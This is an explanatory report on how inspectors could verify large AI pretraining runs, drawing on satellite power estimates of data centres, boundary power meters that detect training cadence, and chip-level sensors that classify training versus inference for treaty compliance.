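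Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes bigger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Several independent sources narrow the range of estimates for a data center's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

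### Huawei's site at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied these methods to a campus in Inner Mongolia, where permits are scarcer. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye ruled out large numbers of AI chips there. The other two zones contain four finished buildings with dense cooling, and the model estimates that these buildings hold 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

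To find out which buildings were running, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, an image effect that indicates movement. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, 20 months later. A second building was running by May 2026 and a third by August. A local government notice from September recorded the completion of the fourth, which Epoch AI expected to start running in December.

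The racks are probably not full, so Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. This lowers the figure for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to 216, and leaves 170 for the three in use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives two rough checks on the 286, with 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the backup generators.

Estimating the number of chips from power adds more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If a rule set a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a regulator could not tell from the images alone whether Horinger was over it.

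### What 100,000 chips look like today

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s at 650 watts each, about what they drew in Olmo 3's pretraining. With the same multiplier for the rest of the data centre, the site draws

100,000 × 650 W × 2.088 ≈ 136 MW

Builders have to plan for the chips' rated maximum of 700 watts, which would bring the total to 146 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about a million US homes, so 136 megawatts would supply roughly 136,000. The same power would run a small aluminium smelter making 85,000 tonnes a year, at around 14 megawatt-hours per tonne.

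This is now ordinary for an AI site. The table's figure of 113 megawatts for the example excludes cooling and electrical losses. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Site | Owner | Users | Computing power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
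| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Probably various | 170 | 81,000 |
| Worked example | – | – | 113 | 100,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity, because its Amazon chips do less computation per watt. Power is therefore a poor guide to computing capacity unless the observer also knows which chips the site uses.

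A site can be big enough for a very large pretraining run without being big enough to attract special attention. The 96 sites in the database average about 157 megawatts of computing equipment, so the example is smaller than average. It would have stood out two years ago. Colossus 1 held the world record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At the speed of Meta's test, 100,000 H100s could still complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about eight and a half months.

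### Who uses the chips

Observers can also infer little about how a site is used from its capacity, because the site's owner is often not the developer working there. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were not yet installed. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11%. If they take six months, about 12 million were running and its share was 14%.

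According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and inference. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024 when measured by spending, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute and well under 1% of the world's. An observer who finds an OpenAI site therefore knows that pretraining might happen there, but most of the chip time at that site, or any similar one, is probably used for something else.

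Estimates for other companies are less precise. Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 could have been from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google shares its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* gives the site's power, chips and cost, but lists DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

A data center's users can also change while its permits and cooling towers stay the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google.

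The user of the chips may even be in another country. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from remote access to chips. A search of sites in China would not find pretraining that a Chinese developer runs on rented machines abroad.

Hardware counts do not separate training from inference, so analysts have to estimate the split from how much compute each use needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's chatbots, video generators, recommendation systems and other uses, and estimates 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 128,000 for training. Dividing the sum by 20%, the assumed share of all chips in use at a given moment, gives a total of 2.8 million, close to the 2.7 million a colleague had reached by counting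 chips. But assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, so the agreement does little to confirm the split.

### Does any purchase point to pretraining?

The type of chip is weak evidence of how it will be used. Huawei presented the Ascend 950DT as a chip for training and decoding. DeepSeek reportedly wants its 160,000 chips for serving users and has no current plans to train on them. The order would look the same if DeepSeek did plan to train on them, and it could decide to do so later without buying anything else. A chip made only for inference would be evidence against pretraining, though it could still generate rollouts for RL.

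The best candidate for an early sign of pretraining is a high-speed network that joins the whole site, because pretraining depends on one. A developer that planned only to serve users would need fast links mainly within each group of chips that holds a copy of the model, and would have little reason to pay for enough switches and optical cable to connect 100,000 chips at high speed.

The groups of chips used to serve models have grown, and so have the networks that link them. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei system that links 384 chips in 16 racks through 6,912 optical modules. It can give each expert in a mixture-of-experts model its own piece of silicon, which is useful for both training and serving. An order for fast links between racks is therefore no longer a sign of training. A clearer sign would be an order for the next layer of the network, which in this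 case would join about 260 of these systems into one cluster of 100,000 chips.

Even that network layer would not show that a site is meant for pretraining. RL also needs it when generation and training take turns on the same chips, and a company that wants to move its chips freely between jobs has a reason to install it everywhere. An observer would learn more from its absence, since a site without it is poorly suited to synchronous training across all its chips. But the equipment is indoors, where satellites cannot see it, and Epoch AI's definition of a site does not specify whether its buildings share a network. An observer would need the supplier's records or an inspection to find out.

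When outsiders have a hint about phase, it tends to come from the companies. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers at Horinger are for large-model training and inference, which does little to narrow down the phase. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose operator has said that it handles requests related to training. Under an international agreement, such a statement would come from the party under inspection. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff.

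## Can a site's power meter show which phase is running?

A power meter at the site boundary could probably distinguish a large pretraining run from ordinary chatbot traffic if it takes at least two readings a second. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, which did not cover RL. A meter would also have trouble telling pretraining from other kinds of synchronous training.

### Over hours and days

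Over hours, pretraining draws steady power near the site's maximum, interrupted by sudden drops. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this load to that of a large industrial plant. When the chips stop to save a checkpoint or wait for one another, the site's power can fall to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as fast. When the site is serving users, its power use varies with demand, in daily and weekly cycles with occasional surges.

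In practice the contrast may be weaker. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power of AI jobs on H100 chips and used the readings to simulate a year at two sites, one serving models and the other running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. The serving site's load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. The other site's load also had a daily cycle, because people submitted more jobs after 8 a.m. The ratio of peak to average power was similar at the two sites, unless most of the servers were idle.

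| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning site | Serving site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

A daily cycle therefore suggests that many people, whether customers or researchers, are sending work to the site. A flat load suggests that the site is full, which could be due to a single pretraining run, a long queue of small jobs, a heavily used chatbot or an RL generator.

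The sudden drops are more informative. Each failure that interrupted Llama 3's pretraining stopped thousands of chips together. If 100,000 H100s went from 650 watts each to 72.5 watts, the idle level Vercellino and colleagues measured, their total power draw would fall from 65 megawatts to about 7. At a serving site, a broken chip stops only the small group that shares its copy of the model. Even a meter that takes one reading a minute could show a restart that lasts several minutes.

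Such a drop still does not identify pretraining, because a large fine-tuning or colocated RL job also stops on all its chips at once. Some drops also have causes outside the site. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre load to disconnect from the grid, regardless of what the chips were running.

### Why chips in step produce a large swing

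Power use during pretraining also has a much faster cycle. In each step, the chips draw more power while they compute than while they wait to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large production job on H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so a cycle lasted between a third of a second and five seconds.

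The swing shows up at the site's meter because the chips make it together. Suppose the power of each of N chips typically varies by a watts. If they all rise and fall at the same moment, the total varies by

N × a

If their variations are unrelated, some chips rise while others fall. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total has a variance of N × a², and its typical variation is the square root of that:

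√N × a

If the power draw of each of 100,000 chips typically varies by 200 watts, the total varies by 20 megawatts when the chips vary in step, but by only about 63 kilowatts when they vary independently. Real serving falls between these cases, because the chips that hold one copy of a model work together. If the chips form 12,500 independent groups of eight, the total varies by about 180 kilowatts, which is less than 1% of the variation when all the chips are in step.

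Vercellino and colleagues' measurements agree with the first formula. They fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers and trained an image generator on 1 to 16, with four H100s in each server. In both, the standard deviation of the power grew in proportion to the number of servers. These jobs used at most 64 chips, and on a larger cluster the chips might drift slightly out of step. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips and reports that power peaks on different chips were a few milliseconds apart even in synchronous pretraining. Such small timing differences barely weaken a cycle that lasts a second.

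Power grids depend on the second formula, a principle engineers call load diversity. Households switch things on at different times, so their combined peak is well below the sum of their separate peaks. The gap is typically 30–70%, according to Bashir and colleagues. A training run has no such gap, so grid engineers were studying its power swings before anyone proposed using them for monitoring.

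### The Ko and Zhu model

The most useful description of these swings comes from that engineering work. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled AI sites to find out whether they could destabilise a grid. Each cycle in their model has a high-power part, when the chips compute, and a low-power part, when they communicate. The length of cycle i is

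Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ))

where f₀ is the run's iteration cadence in hertz and ξᵢ a random number, usually within 0.1 of zero, that makes some cycles longer than others. Power is about P in the high part and (1 − μ) × P in the low part, where μ is the average drop. Smaller random variations make both levels uneven.

| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Length of a cycle | 0.7–2 seconds | 1.4–3.3 seconds |
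| Share of the cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in power | 30% | 80% |

Ko and Zhu based these values on published studies, because companies do not release readings from whole sites. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta found the results highly consistent with their experience, which is some support but not a comparison with data. Ko and Zhu also assumed that one training run uses 90% of a site's AI power, and they left inference out of the model because they expected it to run on separate, smaller sites.

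An inspector could not identify a site's phase from this table alone. The two ranges of cadence overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 hertz, and the depth of a drop is of little use unless the inspector knows the job's size. A 30% drop in a 65-megawatt job and an 80% drop in a 24-megawatt job both lower the site's power by about 20 megawatts. Power drops in pretraining may also be much deeper than in the model. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% during communication. The fine-tuning column describes only the early part of a run, since Ko and Zhu expect power to stay high and vary little later.

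### The swing from 100,000 chips

For 100,000 H100s at 650 watts each, Ko and Zhu's average drop gives

100,000 × 650 W × 0.30 = 19.5 MW

The whole site would draw about 136 megawatts, so its meter would show a swing of about 14%, roughly once a second.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives 66.7 megawatts for the same number of H100s. It assumes that each chip's power falls from its 700-watt limit to 100 watts, and allows for losses in the power supply. Almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the size of this drop.

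Olmo 3's average power, calculated at 649 watts per chip, gives a rough check on both estimates. Chips that spent 80% of each cycle at 700 watts and 20% at 100 watts, as the higher estimate assumes, would average 580 watts. A 30% drop for a quarter of each cycle would give an average of about 648 watts, which is very close to Olmo 3's. A drop to 100 watts would also fit, but only if it lasted less than a tenth of the cycle. The depth of the drop probably varies between runs, depending on how much of the communication happens while the chips are still computing.

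Operators' reports support the order of magnitude. Choukse and colleagues describe swings of tens of megawatts within one data centre. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts at the company's scale. It describes the same pattern in the racks, across the data centre and at the connection to the utility. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) also give tens of megawatts for training in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, and expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step. None of these reports gives the number of chips behind a swing, so they cannot show whether 20 megawatts is right for 100,000 chips.

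A detector looks for the regular wave within this swing. If power simply switches between two levels, the formula that Krajacic and colleagues use gives the wave's amplitude as

A = (2 × ΔP / π) × sin(π × D)

where ΔP is the full swing and D the share of the cycle at high power. For 19.5 megawatts and the middle of Ko and Zhu's range for D, the amplitude is about 10.6 megawatts. The rest of the swing appears as weaker waves at two, three or more times the cadence.

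### How a detector follows the cadence

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for an inspector who can attach a meter to a site but does not trust its operator. It has to cope with a cadence that moves. Heat, a congested network or a failing part can slow every step for seconds or hours. The detector borrows a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for a faint tone that wanders in pitch. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

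1. *Spectrogram.* The detector cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how much each frame varies at each frequency. It keeps 23 narrow bands between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
2. *Contrast map.* It compares each band with the median band in the same frame and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A general rise or fall in the site's power then cancels out, while a regular cycle stands out as a bright spot.
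3. *Path search.* It looks for the path through the 36 frames that collects the most contrast without jumping around.
4. *Decision.* It reports training if the best path scores above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of simulated windows without a main training run would exceed it.

The score in the third step is

V = (1 / n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where n is the number of frames, kⱼ the band that the path occupies in frame j, L the contrast there, and λ the penalty for moving to a neighbouring band, set to 1. Because contrast is a logarithm, a move pays off in a single frame only if the new band is at least e, or about 2.7, times as strong as the old one. A training cadence that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can follow it. Serving produces bright spots as well, but they are scattered, and a path has to pay for many jumps to reach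 them. One simulated inference window scored 0.73, against a threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated sites based on the Ko and Zhu model. Each site's main job was either a training run or inference, and the background of small training and fine-tuning jobs was the same in both cases. For comparison, they tried a simpler test that checks for a strong peak at one fixed frequency. The table gives the share of training runs that each method detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, from 200 windows at each level of drift.

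| Typical drift in the cadence | Path-following detector | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

How much the more complex test helps depends on how far real cadences drift. Llama 3's training speed varied by only 1–2% over the day. For a run with one step a second, that is a shift of 0.01–0.02 hertz, which the simpler test might handle. But Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements of faults that slowed training by tens of percent, which would shift the same cadence by 0.1 hertz or more.

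### What kind of meter it takes

The meter can be slow by laboratory standards. The detector worked almost perfectly with 20, 10, 5 or 2 readings a second, but with one reading a second it detected only 33% of runs. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. With such a filter, the detector would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Each reading also has to cover a short enough time. With readings averaged over half a second, the detector caught 94% of runs, compared with 32% for a full second. Averaging reduces a wave of frequency f by a factor of

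|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

where τ is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle a second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the wave. A one-second average keeps nothing, because every reading covers one complete cycle and comes out the same.

Many existing meters are too slow. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the company's systems record them only every few seconds. Utilities typically compare a site's planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. An inspector would usually have to install a new meter, although parts of the grid have faster instruments. Mughees and colleagues describe how Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, traced a persistent oscillation of about 14.7 hertz to a single data-centre campus. The oscillation was far faster than training iterations repeat and may have had nothing to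 do with training, but the case shows that a utility can sometimes trace an oscillation to its source from outside the site.

### False alarms over longer periods

There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They rank each window's score against 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run and convert the rank into a factor:

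E = 1 / (2 × √p)

where p is roughly the share of those 5,000 windows that scored at least as high. For ordinary windows E averages about 1, so multiplying the factors together rarely gives a large number. The inspector raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gives a factor of about 35, so two of them, or ten minutes of clear evidence, are enough.

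In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this method raised three false alarms. It assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated. At a real site, equipment with a regular cycle could trigger the detector in window after window, and multiplying the factors from those windows would quickly give high confidence in a false detection.

### Limits of the evidence

All the detection results come from simulated power. The training half of the simulation rests on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu had no inference model, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own and chose its strength themselves. They conservatively made inference fluctuate as if the whole site were a single system, although fluctuations from separate copies of a model would partly cancel out. But they also assumed that inference has no steady rhythm, and the 1% false-alarm rate depends on this assumption.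 They acknowledge that large batches of queued requests, or servers that only process prompts, might produce such a rhythm.

Measurements on one chip cannot replace measurements on a cluster. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence on a single A100 chip changed its power by only about 0.4%, because a chip on its own never waits for others. A proper test would need a real cluster with an external meter. They plan to run one but have not yet done so.

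The detector responds to any regular cycle in its range. In a supplementary test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated an ordinary program with a repeating loop, a power controller that switched back and forth, and user requests that arrived in regular pulses. Three classifiers, all more elaborate than the detector, labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a site but does not prove that training took place. Kimpson and colleagues also found that an operator could disguise a training run, but that doing so would be costly.

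Some large pretraining runs step too slowly for the detector, whose search begins at 0.3 hertz. Steps take about 4 seconds for Olmo 3, 6 for Llama 3.1 405B and 20 for Meta's multi-trillion-parameter model, or roughly 0.25, 0.17 and 0.05 hertz. The detector might still catch the first two from the weaker waves at multiples of these frequencies, but its 16-second frame is too short to contain even one 20-second step. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector can search lower frequencies with longer frames. Scaling the whole procedure up twentyfold would take about 1.7 hours of readings instead of five minutes, a small delay for a run that lasts months.

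The detector also does not identify the phase. Mid-training would look the same on the meter, and full fine-tuning on many chips can produce a similar rhythm. Duration would help, because pretraining usually lasts much longer than either. But if a rule allowed fine-tuning or small training runs, an inspector would have to determine which job was producing the rhythm and how large it was. Kimpson and colleagues leave that to a separate measurement of total energy, which they expect to give only a loose limit on the amount of computation.

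RL is harder still to detect. The detector would presumably classify generation as ordinary inference, and a colocated system's minutes-long cycle is far too slow for the detector's range. The trainer's own steps might be fast enough. If 100,000 chips were divided in the same proportion as Olmo 3's GPU-hours, the trainer would have about 29,000, and a 30% drop in their power would be roughly 5.6 megawatts. That could be visible at the meter, but only while the trainer was busy. Kimpson and colleagues did not test an RL run, and they exclude training without synchronous steps. One of their supplementary simulations is labelled asynchronous, but it is still a single repeating cycle with less regular timing.

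### Smoothing for the grid

Operators have strong reasons to smooth out the power swings that the detector needs. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* and reports broken generator parts, cracked turbines and batteries that wore out within weeks. According to one interviewee, gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, and batteries now absorb some of the swings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a rare level-three alert in 2026 that required large data centres to address the risks and respond by 3 August.

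According to Choukse and colleagues, the frequency of power swings matters as much as their size because long transmission lines can resonate below 1 hertz, neighbouring power stations at about 1 to 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines at 7 hertz and above. Utilities may therefore limit both how fast a site's power can change and how much of its variation falls within a critical frequency range. Choukse and colleagues give the example of 0.1 to 20 hertz, which includes every frequency the detector searches.

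Sites can meet such limits in several ways. *EasyRider* turns a rack's abrupt power swings into gradual changes in the power drawn from the grid. NVIDIA has built a minimum power level and limits on how fast power can change into its GB200 chips. Meta uses software that runs meaningless calculations on the chips during pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that on a very large training cluster this removed the training pulses completely and slowed the job by less than 3%. The meter at such a site could show no cadence even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

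Partial smoothing is less of a problem. In the simulations, removing half of the swing near the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. Even with complete smoothing, an inspector could still see the site run near full power for weeks and its load fall during a long restart. But a busy inference site can also have a flat load, so the inspector would lose the clearest difference between training and inference.

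Where batteries smooth the site's power draw, Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter between the batteries and the chips, or metering the batteries themselves, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither helps at a site like Meta's, where the chips' own power draw is already level. A meter that takes a few readings a second would show the same flat load there wherever the inspector placed it.

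## Can sensors at the chip tell training from other work?

Sensors at the chip can tell training from inference with 97–98% accuracy on small test systems. They also detect activity that a site's power meter misses, because a chip reports its memory use and data traffic as well as its power, and a probe on its power cable can take millions of readings a second. But the 2026 studies behind these figures did not try to tell one phase of training from another. Even a small error rate also produces thousands of false alarms at a large site.

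### What training adds inside the chip

Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass and the weight update, which engineers also call the optimiser update. In a typical layer, the forward pass is one large matrix multiplication:

Y = X × W

where X is the layer's input, W its table of weights and Y its output. The backward pass takes two multiplications of about the same size:

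G_X = G_Y × Wᵀ

G_W = Xᵀ × G_Y

where G_Y, G_X and G_W are the gradients for the output, the input and the weights, and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The first multiplication carries the error back to the previous layer, and the second works out how this layer's weights should change. *LLM-PowerTrace* attributes the longer, more uneven stretch of high power in the backward pass to this extra computation.

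In the optimiser update, the chip reads every weight along with its gradient and the optimiser's stored state, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Memory bandwidth limits this work, so the chip's power dips briefly. At 16 bytes per parameter, the chip must read 64 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion parameters, which would take an H800 about 19 milliseconds.

A chip can draw as much power in inference as in training if it processes more tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, but a sensor does not count tokens. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that a chip rated at 700 watts drew as little as 150 watts while generating one answer at a time, and close to 700 with large batches of long answers.

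The ratio of arithmetic to memory use does not reliably distinguish training from inference either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference setups on one type of H100, and in 101 of them the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. They collected these once a second, which is too slow to show a single optimiser update. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

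They cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, variability and how strongly a reading repeated after 1 to 20 seconds. A random forest then classified each window by a vote of its 400 decision trees. The version they recommend for practical use first checks whether the work is AI and then whether it is training. The second step leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so it does not depend on what is normal for a particular chip.

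The classifier was right 98.21% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows. Two months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. The 3.06% figure partly fills that gap, though the classifier uses eight readings besides power.

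Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised, and accuracy falls when a disguise is new to the classifier. On ordinary runs, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy for chip models that the classifier already covers. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06%, because all the inference and non-AI runs were ordinary. It may be because the classifier that produced the 3.06% was also trained on the disguised runs, which could have made it more likely to label an unclear window as training.

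The method's accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depends on the variety of examples used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on eight of the nine chip models was at least 99% accurate on ordinary runs from the ninth. Classifiers trained on only one data-centre model were still above 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but those trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting examples from many models. All nine models were made by Nvidia, so the Amazon chips at New Carlisle and the Huawei chips at Horinger would need separate tests.

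The tests were also much smaller than the work a regulator would monitor. The average run lasted less than three minutes, and none used more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their tests did not include services with many simultaneous users.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work:

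- 170 of inference, ten for each of 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters;
- 510 of training, ten for each model in each of three forms: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning that combines several small batches in one update;
- 250 of non-AI work, ten for each of 25 kinds, including the idle chip.

Their classifier was also a random forest, with 30 features that mostly describe how much the current varies at different frequencies. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models it had not been trained on. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

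The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Power stayed fairly level during the forward and backward passes, then dipped briefly and deeply during the update. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower and cheaper probe might be enough.

The update may be harder to find in a large pretraining run. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. Meta's multi-trillion-parameter model takes about 20 seconds per step, so most five-second recordings of it would contain none. The dip might also be shorter, because the chips divide the update among themselves. In Olmo 3's pretraining, each chip held about 500 million parameters. Reading them at the H800's memory speed would take about 2.4 milliseconds. Longer recordings would capture a complete update, and the probe is fast enough to detect such a short dip,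 but the classifier would probably need new examples. It could also use the pauses in which chips exchange results, which do not occur when a chip trains alone.

In the inference recordings, the models processed prompts but never wrote answers. This made training and inference harder to tell apart in one respect, because the chip did the same forward pass in both. But a chatbot spends much of its time decoding (writing answers), which, like the optimiser update, is limited by memory speed. A service that alternates between processing prompts and writing answers might therefore produce dips that look like updates.

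### What the results say about phase

A third study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a verifier that learned only from power readings taken while Llama models were being trained. It measures how far any new recording is from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close. Inference was further away, as was training an image classifier called ResNet-50. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

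This method does not need examples of everything else a chip might do. The graded distances also suggest that power readings carry some information about the kind of training, as well as whether training is happening. But the study compared types of model, not phases of training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine built-in readings | External current probe | Power readings |
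| Most chips in one run | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Training samples | Short training and fine-tuning runs | Fine-tuning | Llama, Qwen, BERT and ResNet-50 |
| Inference samples | Language, image and speech models | Language models processing prompts | Llama and Qwen |
| RL samples | None | None | None |

Much of this evidence uses fine-tuning as a proxy for training. *LLM-PowerTrace* does so explicitly, on the grounds that fine-tuning has the same forward pass, backward pass and update as other training. That is reasonable for separating training from inference, but because these steps are shared, a few seconds of readings from one chip may look much the same in pretraining and full fine-tuning. An inspector would need to know the job's length and size to tell them apart, as with a site's power meter.

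None of the three studies tested RL. Judging from their designs, their classifiers should label the generator as inference, and the trainer as training only while it is busy.

In Olmo 3's RL run, the generator took 71% of the chip time and the trainer's chips were idle for about three-quarters of theirs, so only about 7% of the chip time went on calculating updates. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, and assuming that each window was either all training or all something else, the classifier would flag about 10% of the windows as training, compared with about 3% at a site that only served users. A separate record for each chip would make the difference easier to see, because the trainer's chips would be flagged about 27% of the time.

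Colocated RL might be the easiest to recognise. The same chips alternate between generation and training, so a sensor that labelled successive windows could look for a regular alternation. Energy-saving controls might make this clearer. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that sets a separate clock speed for each stage, and in one test 32 H100s ran at 1,650 megahertz for generation and 1,350 for training. Clock speed is one of the nine built-in readings, so the alternation would show up directly.

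Testing any of this requires labelled readings from real runs. *open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a LessWrong post, argues that leading AI companies have runs of the right size but probably will not share the labels, and that independent researchers willing to share them lack the chips. It suggests starting with publicly funded projects such as Switzerland's Apertus, an open model trained on a cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

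### A 3% error rate on 100,000 chips

Some agreements would depend on telling chips used for training from chips used for other work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large-scale training but let countries keep running existing chatbots under supervision. Inspectors would have to check many chips that were being used only for permitted work.

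Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, all serving users. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, one check of every chip would produce

100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060

wrong flags. Checking every 30 seconds would produce about 8.8 million a day. The rate at a real site could be higher or lower, since the 3.06% is an average over inference and non-AI work.

Suppose that 1,000 of the chips are training. The classifier would correctly flag about 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,029 of the rest, so about a quarter of the flags would be right. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the flags were right, largely because more than half of the runs were training.

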